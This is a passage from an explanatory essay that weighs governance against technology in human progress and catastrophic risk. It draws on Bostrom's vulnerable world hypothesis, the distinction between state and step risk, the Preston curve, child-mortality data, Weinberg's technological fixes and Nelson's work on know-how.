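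Bostrom regards his hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. The historical record can support either side. No invention has devastated the whole world, though Bostrom notes that European ships and weapons could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas. Nielsen points out that individuals have gained far more power to do harm over the past four centuries, yet violence between individuals has fallen. One common explanation, which he takes seriously, is that better norms and institutions have more than offset the added danger. That is good evidence that governance can keep up with technology, but weaker evidence about rare, enormous disasters, because a falling murder rate is a poor guide to the chance of a nuclear war.

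Nielsen expects that under present institutions somebody will eventually discover a *recipe for ruin*, meaning simple, cheap instructions that a small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. Researchers have already made mousepox far deadlier by accident, and in the 1980s and 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought weapons that could kill nearly everyone. Nielsen admits that he has no full argument for his prediction and that people's views on it depend heavily on their training. But not knowing of a recipe is little reassurance, because even experts can misjudge what is possible. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off.

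### Getting the protective inventions first

Halting all research would be impractical and, in Bostrom's view, itself a catastrophe. He proposes *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. This could help even if people will eventually invent everything possible, because the order would still matter. A world that learns to detect and treat new diseases quickly before anyone can easily design them is much safer than one that gains these abilities in the opposite order.

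Some choices about which technologies to slow down or speed up are easy. Bostrom would discourage laser enrichment of uranium because it could let a country make bomb material in a smaller plant with less energy, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that. He would encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks and better ways to find secret weapons programs. An advantage of this approach is that it can start without a world government. A single scientist can decline a project, and a foundation can pay for one kind of research instead of another.

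Other choices run into the problem von Neumann described, since a machine that synthesizes DNA could help someone make a vaccine or a pathogen. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored firms could sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that not every laboratory needs its own machine. That would require a new rule and someone to enforce it. Nielsen also expects markets to supply too little safety and sometimes to oppose it. He favors accelerating safety along with everything else, which he calls *coceleration*, but someone must decide what counts as safety and pay for it, and for large programs that is usually a government.

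It may also be impossible to invent a good defense against some dangers. Bostrom thinks nuclear weapons may be one of them. Changing the order of inventions then gives governments time to respond in other ways, but does not remove the danger.

### Whether it matters how soon the future arrives

If people can't reliably speed up only the good parts of progress, they could still try to speed up all of it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *How useful is "Progress"?* (2013) that this matters much less than people think, because humanity would reach the same outcome sooner. If everything that happened between 1900 and 2000 had happened a century earlier, many people in the nineteenth century would have lived longer and more comfortably. But they would also have had nuclear weapons a century earlier, with much the same institutions for controlling them. Christiano's argument is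 about the long run, and faster progress could still help someone who is ill today and waiting for a cure.

Ord later sharpened the point in an essay for the research organization Forethought, *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). He asks what would happen if science, the economy, culture and moral norms were all one year ahead of where they would otherwise have been. The answer depends on what eventually ends human history.

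Suppose history has five periods left and life improves steadily, so they are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, or 15 in total. Moving everything forward by one period means skipping the first. If an outside event such as the death of the sun ends history on a fixed date, people gain a new period worth 6 at the end, and the total rises to 20. But if people end history themselves by reaching some final invention, the end also comes one period sooner, and the total falls to 14. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps improving, since the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

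Ord calls himself an advocate for progress, but he objects that historians have shown how much it improved people's lives without asking whether it also brings humanity's end closer. If it does, he thinks it may be better to speed up moral and institutional progress, and perhaps to delay some technology. Governance would then be the bottleneck in a strong sense, because more technical progress would do harm.

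### When speed makes people safer

The best reply is that faster progress could get people through the dangerous period before a catastrophe happens. Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor, develop this argument in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). Whether it works depends on the kind of risk, a distinction that comes from Bostrom's earlier writing and that *State vs. step risk* explains. A *state risk* comes from staying in a situation and adds up over time, as the risk from asteroids does. A *step risk*, or *transition risk*, comes from moving to a new situation, as when people try a new invention for the first time.

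If a state risk brings a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe each year, and lasts 300 years until people have technology that ends it, the chance of getting through is 0.998 to the power of 300, or about 55 percent. The 0.2 percent figure is close to Ord's estimate of one in six over a century, which is about 0.18 percent a year.

| Change | Yearly risk | Years of danger | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
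| None | 0.2% | 300 | 55% |
| Progress is twice as fast | 0.2% | 150 | 74% |
| Better governance halves the risk | 0.1% | 300 | 74% |
| Both | 0.1% | 150 | 86% |
| Progress is twice as fast, but the risk doubles | 0.4% | 150 | 55% |

Halving the period improves the chance of survival as much as halving the risk per unit of time, because survival depends on their product. For a pure state risk, then, neither speed nor governance is the bottleneck, and the sensible choice is whichever takes fewer resources to improve.

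Now suppose that the risk comes with each invention. People will make 60 dangerous inventions on the way to safety, and each has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Their chance of survival is again about 55 percent, whether the inventions take 300 years or 150, because working twice as fast means twice as many dangerous inventions a year, as in the last row of the table. Handling each invention carefully enough to halve its risk raises the chance of survival to 74 percent. Such care depends mostly on governance, though protective technology can help. If hurrying makes people careless and raises the risk of each invention to 1.5 percent, the chance of survival falls to about 40 percent.

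Stopping technological development altogether would avoid the remaining step risks but leave people with the state risks they already have. If those risks totaled 0.2 percent a year, humanity would have about a 14 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years and almost no chance of surviving 10,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returned the world to its condition in 1924. People might be safer for a while, but they would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

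All of this assumes that the danger eventually ends. If it never does, catastrophe is certain in the long run, however fast technology advances. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that when the danger persists, high risk can make safety work less valuable, because people who survive one century probably won't survive many more. He has complained that writers on the subject mostly assert without good reasons that the danger is temporary.

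### Whether richer people would buy more safety

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner for the whole world decides each year how much consumption to give up for safety, for example by banning risky products or paying to detect pandemics. When people are poor, they badly need more goods and have less to lose, so the planner accepts the risks of new technology. As they grow richer, another purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the planner spends more on safety. Risk therefore rises and then falls, a pattern called a *Kuznets curve* after the economist Simon Kuznets. Economists think pollution sometimes follows the same pattern as countries develop.

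The result depends on two assumptions. First, safety measures must be effective enough that when technology advances, people could keep their consumption the same, spend all the gains on safety and end up with less risk. Second, each doubling of consumption must cut the value of an extra dollar by more than half. If that value falls more slowly, risk does not decline fast enough, and catastrophe becomes certain in the long run even with a perfect planner.

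In a simulation with ordinary economic values for growth and patience and a current risk of 0.1 percent a year, the risk peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, making every future year 10 percent less risky would raise it by nearly 3 points.

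The planner is the weakest part of the reply. Carl Shulman, who studies catastrophic risks, objected to an early draft in a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. He argued that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals, and that this fear can persist however rich they become. The Cold War supports his argument. The United States grew much richer between 1950 and 1986, while the world's nuclear arsenals grew to about 70,000 warheads. Bostrom estimates that getting rid of all or most of them could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. The superpowers kept their weapons because neither could trust the other to disarm, not because disarming was too expensive.

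Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a severe and lasting enough policy failure could reverse their result. They also give an example in which safety improves on a fixed schedule, however fast technology advances. In it, people may survive indefinitely if technology advances slowly, but catastrophe becomes certain if it advances much faster. Ord worries about roughly this situation, with institutions improving at their own slow pace.

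The reply therefore shows that growth can make people safer *if* governments respond to wealth by buying safety, not that governance matters less than growth. A newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and could easily be high. That is a good argument against stopping all technical progress, but a much weaker one against slowing a particular dangerous technology.

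### Which dangers are which

Asteroids and supervolcanoes are state risks, so getting better technology sooner would help, but these risks are so small that they are a weak reason to hurry. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year, which is more than a thousand times smaller than the risk in the worked example.

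Nuclear war is also mostly a state risk, because the danger lasts as long as the arsenals do. Faster technical progress shortens that period only if it produces something that ends the danger, and some inventions would make the danger worse. For instance, a reliable way to track missile submarines could tempt a country to strike first, because its enemy could no longer count on being able to retaliate. The number of warheads has fallen to about 12,000, mainly because of arms agreements and the end of the Cold War. In *The Precipice revisited* (2024), Ord judges that nuclear risk has risen again since Russia invaded Ukraine, partly because of a possible new arms race. Politics caused most of these changes, so the case for governance is strongest for nuclear war.

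The first test of a new kind of bomb, or the first run of a new kind of physics experiment, carries a step risk, which is a risk that comes from taking the step itself. Doing it sooner does not make it safer. The risk from the arrival of much more capable AI may be largely of this kind too.

Engineered pandemics pose both a one-time risk and a continuing one. Nobody can undo the publication of a method for making a virus deadlier, and anyone with the skill can use it in any later year. Careful rules about what to research and publish reduce the first risk, and quick progress in vaccines and detection can shorten how long the second lasts. Ord draws a mixed lesson from Covid-19, which exposed weak global institutions but also led to faster vaccine development.

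The harm from climate change depends on how much carbon people have emitted in total, so it fits neither description well. Faster growth powered by coal increases the harm, while faster progress in solar power reduces it, so which technology advances matters more than the overall speed. Ord thinks the risk of extreme warming has fallen, partly because countries have made progress on emissions and partly because scientists understand the climate better.

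### The price of Bostrom's remedy

Bostrom sees only two general protections for a world with black balls: policing that can stop almost any individual, and global governance that can compel states to cooperate. He doubts that persuasion would work against Type 1 dangers. Halving the number of people who want to destroy civilization might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because one person with a sufficiently powerful weapon would be enough.

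In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom describes what preventive policing might look like. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones, and officers would step in when software flagged something suspicious in the recordings. If the system cost $140 per person a year, he calculates, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world output. Governments might have to build it in advance, since instructions for a weapon could spread online within hours.

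Bostrom does not advocate building this surveillance system, and he lists its drawbacks. Despots could use it to prevent rebellion, people might stop saying or trying anything unusual, and a bad world government might never allow a better one to replace it. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter essay in favor of faster progress, notes that Ord considers permanent global tyranny, a "world in chains", an existential catastrophe in its own right. Any estimate of existential risk then has to include it. If surveillance cut the yearly risk of destruction from 0.2 to 0.1 percent but added a 0.1 percent yearly risk of permanent tyranny, the chance of avoiding both for 300 years would still be 55 percent.

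Bostrom's remedy also differs from what most people mean by good government. He writes that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, an otherwise admirably governed country that refused to monitor its citizens out of respect for their privacy would be like a failed state. Many people would consider that country better governed than its neighbors.

The conflict is much milder for the narrower measures that Bostrom also recommends, such as background checks for workers in certain biology laboratories, licenses for risky equipment and monitoring of DNA synthesis. These measures would protect against only some of the dangers, but governments could introduce them without filming everyone.

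## The case that technology does most of the work

Inventions have improved people's lives even under very bad governments, although governments waste some inventions and mishandle others. A child born in Haiti today can expect to live over 15 years longer than an American born in 1900, and few people would credit Haiti's government for that. People who think technology drives most progress see this as the normal pattern, and they think waiting for better government usually delays improvements unnecessarily.

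### Changing the device instead of the people

The classic statement of this view comes from Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory. He coined the term *technological fix* in 1965 (Johnston, 2018) and explained why such fixes appealed to him in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966). Solving a social problem requires persuading a great many people to behave differently, often against their immediate interest, while solving a technical problem takes far fewer decisions. For example, once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, setting up the project was fairly simple.

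One of Weinberg's examples is birth control. A woman on the pill has to stay motivated every day, and one lapse can undo months of effort, whereas an intrauterine device (IUD) requires only one decision. He also repeated an observation by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader that safer cars would reduce road deaths sooner than a campaign for careful driving. For dry regions, he wanted nuclear plants that turn seawater into fresh water, so that nobody would have to persuade Californians to give up their lawns.

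He applied the idea to poverty and war too. Mass production had made so many goods that capitalist countries were achieving many of Marx's aims without a revolution. The hydrogen bomb had made leaders afraid of large wars, which he thought did more for peace than religious leaders had by telling people to love their neighbors. He admitted that this peace was fragile. He wrote that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another, and that introducing them takes political action. He concluded that technology would never replace social engineering, although it could make some problems easier and allow more time to solve the rest.

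Weinberg's examples have had mixed results. Nuclear desalination never spread as he predicted, though plants that use membranes now supply most of Israel's drinking water. India's IUD campaign faltered within a few years because many women suffered bleeding and pain, and clinics gave them little care afterwards. Safer cars were more successful. The US road safety agency estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved about 613,000 American lives since 1960. But seat belts accounted for more than half of those lives, and most Americans didn't wear them until states began to require it in the 1980s. Seat belts therefore needed one law to make manufacturers install them and another to make people use them. They still made the social problem easier, because it is easier to get people to fasten a belt than to drive well. Fixes differ in how much people must do for them to work, and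 Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson later proposed rules for choosing among them.

### Longer lives at the same income

In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston published a graph that has become the most important evidence for this side. It plots each country's life expectancy against its average income. The points form a curve that rises steeply among poor countries and flattens among rich ones. Preston drew the curve for several decades of the twentieth century and found that it had moved upward, so people in the 1960s lived longer than people in equally rich countries had in the 1930s.

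A country can therefore gain years of life by moving along the curve or because the curve shifts up. Suppose that people live 45 years on average in countries with an income of $1,000 per head, and 50 years in countries with $2,000. A country whose income rises from $1,000 to $2,000 gains 5 years by moving along the curve. If the whole curve has meanwhile shifted up by 10 years, its people live 60 years on average. Income then explains a third of the 15-year gain, and the shift explains the rest.

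Preston estimated that the shift in the curve accounted for 75 to 90 percent of the worldwide rise in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s, and rising incomes for 10 to 25 percent. *Health income and the Preston Curve* (2022), a study of the past 150 years, confirms that the curve shifted. Average incomes stagnated or fell across countries between 1914 and 1950, yet life expectancy rose steadily from 1920 to 1970, helped by the spread of medical knowledge.

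However, the shift includes everything that raises life expectancy apart from a country's own income. Preston attributed it to medical progress, but better health ministries and more schools would also push the curve up. *Education and Health* describes a later study in which Preston found that an extra 10 percentage points of literacy went with about two more years of life expectancy. Life expectancy also varies a good deal among countries with the same income. *Why do some countries do better or worse in life expectancy* reports that from 2014 to 2018, people in Ethiopia and Brazil lived longer than their countries' incomes would predict, while Americans lived shorter lives than theirs would. The United States has plenty of medical technology, so something else must be lowering its life expectancy.

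### A child in Haiti and a child in America in 1900

In 1900 the United States was the richest country in the world, and nearly one in five of its children died before the age of five. *Fatal Years*, by Preston and Haines, bases this estimate on the 1900 census, which asked women how many children they had borne and how many were still alive, because the states that registered deaths reliably covered only 26 percent of the population. Privileged families also lost children at appalling rates. Even doctors' children did only slightly better than average, because doctors knew so little that could have saved them.

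In Haiti, 5.3 percent of children die before the age of five, according to the country table in ONE's *The Hope Report 2026* (2026). Haiti's president was assassinated in 2021, armed gangs have since taken over most of the capital, and average income is a fraction of what Americans had in 1900. Yet a Haitian child faces less than a third of the risk that an American child faced in 1900. Other countries also compare well with the America of 1900. WHO's *Child mortality (under 5 years)* shows only Niger, Nigeria and Somalia with rates above 100 deaths per 1,000 births in 2024. Niger's rate was 117 in UN figures reported by W24 (2024), far below the American rate in 1900.

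The obvious explanation is that vaccines, antibiotics and treatments for dehydration now exist and work for almost anyone who gets them. A rich, literate population without them did worse than a poor population with some of them.

But foreign governments and charities pay for much of Haiti's health care, so part of what looks like technology overcoming bad government is the work of foreign institutions. ONE, which campaigns for more aid, projects that global aid cuts will cause 22 million additional deaths by 2030, including those of 5.4 million children. ONE has an interest in the result, but even a tenth of that figure would be 2.2 million deaths, caused entirely by political decisions about technology that already exists.

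### Why ideas can keep raising incomes

Income has a similar history, and growth theory offers a reason why technology should matter more in the long run. The economist Charles Jones begins from Romer's point that ideas are nonrival. In the simplest model in Jones (2022), *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, income per person is

y = A^σ × (1 − s)

where *A* is the stock of ideas, σ is how strongly ideas raise output, and *s* is the share of people who do research instead of making goods. Population doesn't appear in the formula because everyone can use the whole stock of ideas.

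Jones then adds a term *M* for how well an economy allocates its people and resources. Income is proportional to *M*, which can't go above 1, the value for an economy with no waste. Much of what good governance does for the economy would raise *M*. A country that goes from 0.5 to 1 doubles its income but can gain no more this way, whereas the stock of ideas has no upper limit.

American income per person has grown by around 2 percent a year for 150 years, which multiplies it by almost 20. In 2009 the economists Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow estimated that manufacturing productivity would rise by 30 to 50 percent in China and by 40 to 60 percent in India if those countries allocated labor and capital among their factories as well as the United States does. Those are very large gains for any reform, but about 20 years of growth at the American rate would match them.

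Jones's own accounts of American growth leave more room for governance than this argument suggests. Of the 2 percentage points of yearly growth since 1950, he attributes only 1 point to new ideas. Education contributed 0.5, a larger share of people in work 0.2, and better allocation 0.3. The last figure is a rough guess based on a study of how falling discrimination let more women and Black Americans do the work they were best at. Public schools and civil rights laws contributed to these gains. Most of the contribution from ideas also came from a growing share of people doing research, and someone has to keep paying for that growth as ideas become harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as much research effort as it did in the early 1970s.

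The model is also consistent with large gaps between countries. Productivity in Italy and Spain fell for two decades, and Jones points out that those countries had not lost any ideas. He thinks the logical explanation is that they were allocating resources worse. Misallocation also helps explain why some countries are so much more productive than others that can use the same ideas.

### Ways around a missing bank or hospital

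Some technologies let people manage without an institution that their country lacks. In 2007, when most Kenyans had no bank account, the phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa, which lets people send money by text message and collect cash from local shopkeepers who act as agents. Tavneet Suri and William Jack compared households according to how many M-Pesa agents had opened nearby, and estimated in 2016 that the service had lifted 194,000 households, about 2 percent of Kenya's total, out of extreme poverty.

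Oral rehydration, a drink of water, sugar and salts, replaces the fluids that patients lose through cholera and other diarrheal diseases, and it can help those who cannot reach a hospital. In 1971 war refugees with cholera overwhelmed a hospital at Bangaon, in India, and the supply of intravenous fluid ran low. The physician Dilip Mahalanabis had his team hand out the drink instead, and relatives often gave it to the patients. About 3.6 percent of the patients died, compared with around 30 percent before. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because nobody ran a controlled trial during the epidemic, but later studies left little doubt that the treatment works.

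Plant breeders developed shorter, sturdier wheat and rice that could carry more grain, and farmers across Asia and Latin America began planting them in the 1960s. In a 2021 study, Douglas Gollin, Casper Hansen and Asger Wingender estimated the effect of improved crop varieties, using differences in which crops each country grew and when improved varieties of those crops became available. They estimated that the new varieties raised yields by 44 percent between 1965 and 2010, and that if the varieties had arrived ten years later, income per person in the developing world would have been 17 percent lower in 2010.

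All three technologies bypassed a weak institution, but none bypassed government entirely. Kenya's central bank allowed a phone company to run a payment system without a banking license, and British aid money helped pay for the pilot. Nigeria's regulators didn't let phone companies lead mobile money services for years, and mobile money spread more slowly there. India's government imported the new wheat seed and guaranteed farmers a price for the crop. Rehydration salts cost very little, yet diarrhea still causes 12 percent of deaths between the ages of one month and five years, according to UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026). That is about 310,000 children a year. The death rate from diarrhea at those ages has fallen by 75 percent since 2000, so the treatment and other measures are reaching many more children than before.

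### The progress movement

The writer Jason Crawford has drawn a general outlook from this kind of history. He founded the Roots of Progress Institute and is a leading figure in *progress studies*, a movement that began in 2019 to study what causes improvements in human life and how to get more of them. In a 2021 essay for MIT Technology Review, Crawford called himself a "solutionist", meaning someone who takes problems seriously and expects that people can solve them.

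One of his examples is an 1898 speech in which the chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of wheat because farmers were using up natural sources of nitrogen fertilizer. Crookes called on chemists to make the fertilizer from the air. Fritz Haber did so in a laboratory in 1909, and a factory using his process opened in Germany four years later. By common estimates, synthetic fertilizer now helps feed roughly half the world's population. Persuading people to eat less bread or have fewer children would hardly have had the same effect. The example also fits Weinberg's warning about new problems, because Germany also used the process to make explosives during the First World War.

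Crawford thinks governments matter. In his account, progress speeds up because each part of it helps the others: wealth pays for science, science improves technology, and better communications and institutions help people use both. This is much closer to the square root of *T × G* than to any rule with a bottleneck. Governments can also block progress in this account, which is why many people in the movement try to change permit rules and research funding. They agree with many critics of government about what to do next but disagree about what caused most of the improvement so far.

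### Who dug the sewers and paid the scientists

Crawford has also written that much of the fall in deaths from infectious disease came before antibiotics and most vaccines, from cleaner water, sewers, safer milk and pest control. The economic historian Richard Easterlin used the same history to argue for government in *How Beneficent Is the Market?* (1999). A family that pays for its own drain still lives beside its neighbors' waste, and each household would prefer the others to pay for the sewer. People also had little reason to buy protection from germs they had never heard of. Easterlin concluded that markets could not have caused the fall in mortality. Cities needed boards of health that could tax, inspect, teach and sometimes compel.

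Easterlin accepted that scientific discovery had to come first, since a board of health that blames bad smells for cholera will waste much of its money. But he argued that new knowledge saved few lives until people created institutions to apply it. It is harder to establish how many lives a particular measure saved. In 2005, David Cutler and Grant Miller attributed nearly half of the fall in mortality in major American cities in the early twentieth century to clean water. When Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees re-examined 25 cities in 2022, they found that neither water treatment nor the other city measures they studied had contributed substantially to the fall. That result doesn't refute the economic logic of Easterlin's argument, but its supporters can no longer treat the American waterworks as a settled example.

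The way inventions spread is better evidence that they are not enough on their own. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) covers 25 major technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. It separates how late each technology arrived from how intensively people then used it. On average, a technology took 42 years to reach a country, and non-Western countries then used it at 47 percent of the Western level. Arrival times have become more equal across countries, but the gap in use has widened.

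These differences matter a great deal for income. In 1820 the average Western country was 1.9 times as rich as the average non-Western one, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times as rich. When Comin and Mestieri put only their estimates of technology's arrival and use into a growth model, they accounted for about three-quarters of the widening. They deliberately don't explain why use differs. Interest groups that protect older methods could be responsible, but so could bad roads, expensive credit or a shortage of skilled workers. So although the result shows that invention alone is not enough, it doesn't establish that governance is what's missing.

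Newer technologies spread faster. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extend the same method to 31 technologies and find an average lag of 117 years for the spinning machinery of 1779 and 2 years for 4G mobile networks. They measure 4G by how many people live within range of a signal, not how many use it. By that measure, developing countries are at 135 percent of the rich-country level, and the paper concludes that poor countries have leapfrogged a stage of development. But on its figures for cellphones and the internet, developing countries are still at about 43 or 44 percent.

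The inventions themselves also depended on institutions. In *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), a lecture version of his essay, Weinberg credited nuclear reactors and other wonders of the period to concerted, federally sponsored efforts. An American-backed laboratory in Dhaka did much of the research on oral rehydration, and the Rockefeller Foundation paid for the early work on high-yield wheat in Mexico. A supporter of technology can accept this and reply that the inventions needed only a few good institutions, which could be anywhere. Haiti, for example, has never needed to run a vaccine laboratory. Because ideas are easy to copy, one well-run research program can help people under many bad governments. Delivery is different, because every country needs clinics, roads and honest clerks, whether its own or supplied by outsiders.

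### Change over time and gaps at one time

These arguments are more compatible than they seem, because they often explain different things. The figures below are deaths before age five per 1,000 births, from UN IGME's *Child Mortality Report 2025* (2026).

| Region | 1990 | 2024 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 180.5 | 71.6 | 60% |
| Europe and Northern America | 14.2 | 5.2 | 63% |
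| Eastern Asia | 50.8 | 5.8 | 89% |

Child mortality fell by about the same proportion in sub-Saharan Africa as in Europe and Northern America between 1990 and 2024, although sub-Saharan Africa has many more weak states. We would expect this if better medicine and cheaper delivery were helping everyone. But a child in sub-Saharan Africa was about 13 times as likely to die as one in Europe or Northern America in 1990, and about 14 times in 2024. New technology can't easily explain that gap, since doctors in both places can read the same journals.

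So technology can explain most of the change over time, while governance explains much of the gap between countries at any one time. Governance doesn't explain all of the gap, because African countries are also much poorer and have far more malaria. Only causal studies of institutions could show how much of that poverty results from bad government. A gap can close. Eastern Asia's rate was 3.6 times that of Europe and Northern America in 1990 and only 1.1 times in 2024, though incomes in Eastern Asia also grew extremely fast.

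If present trends continue, UNICEF expects 27.3 million children to die before the age of five between 2025 and 2030. If every country had the average death rate of today's rich countries, 17.4 million of them would survive. That would require money and people to run clinics, but no new inventions. The other 9.9 million would die even at rich-country rates, and saving many of them would probably require new medicine.

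## The case that know-how is what is missing

In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), Richard Nelson asked why a country that could land people on the moon could not give many of its poor citizens safety, health and a good education. People who ask this usually blame a lack of will, or politicians with the wrong incentives. Nelson thought an important part of the answer was that nobody knew how to do it.

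The moon landing was in several ways an easier problem than ending poverty, as John P. Nelson explains in *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?*, a 2021 book review in Issues in Science and Technology. Engineers could build on rockets that already worked, and citizens only had to pay for the program. Everyone agreed on what success meant, so the engineers could divide the work into parts and test each one. People who want to end poverty disagree about what causes it, what would reduce it and how to measure the result. The economist Mariana Mazzucato, whose book Nelson reviews, argues that governments can use the methods of the Apollo program on social problems. Nelson would like this to be true but finds that she doesn't show how to do it.

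### What knowing how involves

Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, uses heart surgery to show how many kinds of knowledge one task can require. The surgeon and the anesthesiologist have different skills and could not replace each other. They learned some of what they know from textbooks, but much of it is *tacit*, meaning they can use it without being able to explain it fully. The engineers who designed the anesthesia machine built some of their own knowledge into it. Someone must also know how to combine all this into an operation. Nelson calls the parts of this know-how that resemble a recipe or a blueprint *physical technologies*, and the ways of dividing, coordinating and managing the work *social technologies*.

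The economist Ricardo Hausmann, a former planning minister of Venezuela, makes a similar distinction. Tools are easy to ship and written instructions easy to share, but know-how in his narrower sense exists only in brains and takes years to acquire. His website defines *collective know-how* as the ability of a group to do what no member could do alone, as when an orchestra plays a symphony. In *Rethinking Innovation*, an article from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, he compares a country's capabilities to letters in Scrabble. Using each letter at most once, three different letters can make 15 strings and six can make 1,956. Most of the strings aren't words, but a country with a few more capabilities can still make many more products.

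This weakens the argument that ideas are easy to copy. A poor country can translate another country's tax law and buy the same software, but it can't copy the skill of a few hundred inspectors who have learned to work together. Hausmann and his colleagues built an index of know-how from the range and rarity of each country's exports, which they report predicts later growth better than the World Bank's governance scores. This is only weak evidence that know-how matters more than governance, because a country probably needs decent courts and ports to export complicated products.

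### Why some fields advance and others don't

Money explains part of the difference between fields. Nelson points out that drug companies expected little profit from treating tropical diseases, and that governments spent little on them. But some wants remain unmet even though anyone who worked out how to satisfy them would get rich, so he looks for another cause.

He thinks the main one is how easily people can experiment. An aircraft designer can put a model wing in a wind tunnel, change its shape and soon see whether it performs better. The tunnel shuts out most of what varies in real flight, but engineers can still learn something reliable about a real aircraft from the result. Other engineers can repeat the test and build on it. Some problems appear only in use, so designers also need to learn from aircraft in service.

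Nelson agrees with the common view that a strong science helps these fields advance, but he thinks the practice also shapes the science. An applied science needs something to experiment on, so it grows strong where the practice is already easy to vary and measure. The science then helps people choose better experiments. Where experiments are slow and their results unclear, the methods and the science both fail to improve.

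Nelson and the economist Edward Wolff had found that industries backed by stronger sciences advanced faster, but Nelson called the rest of his explanation a conjecture. One of his examples was breast cancer, which he treated as a disease that researchers had largely failed to overcome. But by the American Cancer Society's figures, the US death rate from it fell by 44 percent between 1989 and 2022, so a field can look stuck while many small gains are adding up.

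### A vaccine and a classroom

Vaccination and schooling both aim to help individual children, and governments spend heavily on both. Yet *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (Nelson, 2011) describes great advances against disease and little progress in how people educate children.

A teaching method is much harder to standardize and test than a vaccine. A nurse in any clinic can give the same vaccine, and researchers can count who falls ill. But two teachers who believe they are using the same method may do quite different things, and what each child learns also depends on classmates and home life. The lasting effects may take many years to appear. Nelson notes that methods that worked in experimental schools have repeatedly proved hard to reproduce elsewhere.

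Research on learning therefore tends to be either relevant to teaching or precise, but not both. Nelson quotes a US National Research Council report which found that students may not grasp a new idea unless teaching engages with what they already believe. That is useful, but it doesn't tell a teacher what to do in a particular lesson. Brain scientists get more exact results from closely controlled experiments, but the conditions are very unlike a noisy classroom. Nelson contrasts both kinds of research with the discovery that limes prevent scurvy. Sailors could use that discovery long before anyone had heard of vitamins, because an order to drink lime juice is hard to get wrong.

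In *Nature* in 2008, Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, turned this comparison into three rules for predicting when a technological fix will work. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarizes the rules.

| Rule | Vaccines | Teaching children to read |
|---|---|---|
| The technology itself contains most of what links the problem to the solution | The dose does nearly all the work | Much depends on the teacher, the class and the home |
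| People can judge the effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria | Vaccinated people don't get the disease | Experts still disagree about which methods work |
| Research improves a standard technical core that already exists | The core is over 200 years old | No method has stayed dominant |

The first rule explains why a good vaccine can succeed under bad administration. Sarewitz and Nelson observe that American vaccination works well despite "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system". Weinberg had hoped for many fixes of this kind, but the rules suggest they are rare. Sarewitz compares vaccines with masks in *The Vaccine Exception*, written for Issues in Science and Technology during the Covid-19 pandemic. How well a mask works depends on its material, how people wear it and how close together they stand, and he thinks a century of research has done little to reduce uncertainty about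 how well masks work.

The rules predict where research will produce results soon, but they don't show where it is worth doing. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) treat them as a way to screen technologies within a larger policymaking process. Sarewitz says that research on a problem that fails the rules may still succeed eventually, but that governments shouldn't promise quick results from it.

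Nelson thought schooling could change. Factory owners had turned much of the skill of managing workers into fixed routines and then into machines, which engineers could test and improve. He asked whether teaching might be like shoes, where a reasonable number of standard sizes fit most feet. A study in Kenya suggests that standardized teaching sometimes works. Guthrie Gray-Lobe and colleagues (2022) followed children who had entered a lottery for places at a chain of private schools, where teachers read detailed lesson scripts from tablets. After two years, primary pupils who attended were nearly a year of schooling ahead of where they would otherwise have been.

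Another Kenyan experiment supports Nelson's doubts. Tessa Bold and colleagues (2018) studied a program that gave schools an extra teacher on a short contract. Test scores rose where a charity ran the program but not where the government ran it. The researchers also point to opposition from the teachers' union, so a lack of know-how may explain only part of the difference.

Some obstacles exist because people choose to keep them. Nelson writes that a society could drug disruptive pupils or jail the parents of truants, which would probably make experiments in education easier to learn from. But most people, including Nelson, don't want schools like that.

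### Governing as a backward field

Much of governing looks more like teaching than like vaccination. Officials have to coordinate people with their own beliefs and aims. A finance minister can't rerun a year with a different budget, and voters disagree about what a good result would be. Nelson thinks economics and the study of management are weak for the same reasons as the study of education. He argues that economists can make their science precise only by studying something much simpler than a real economy.

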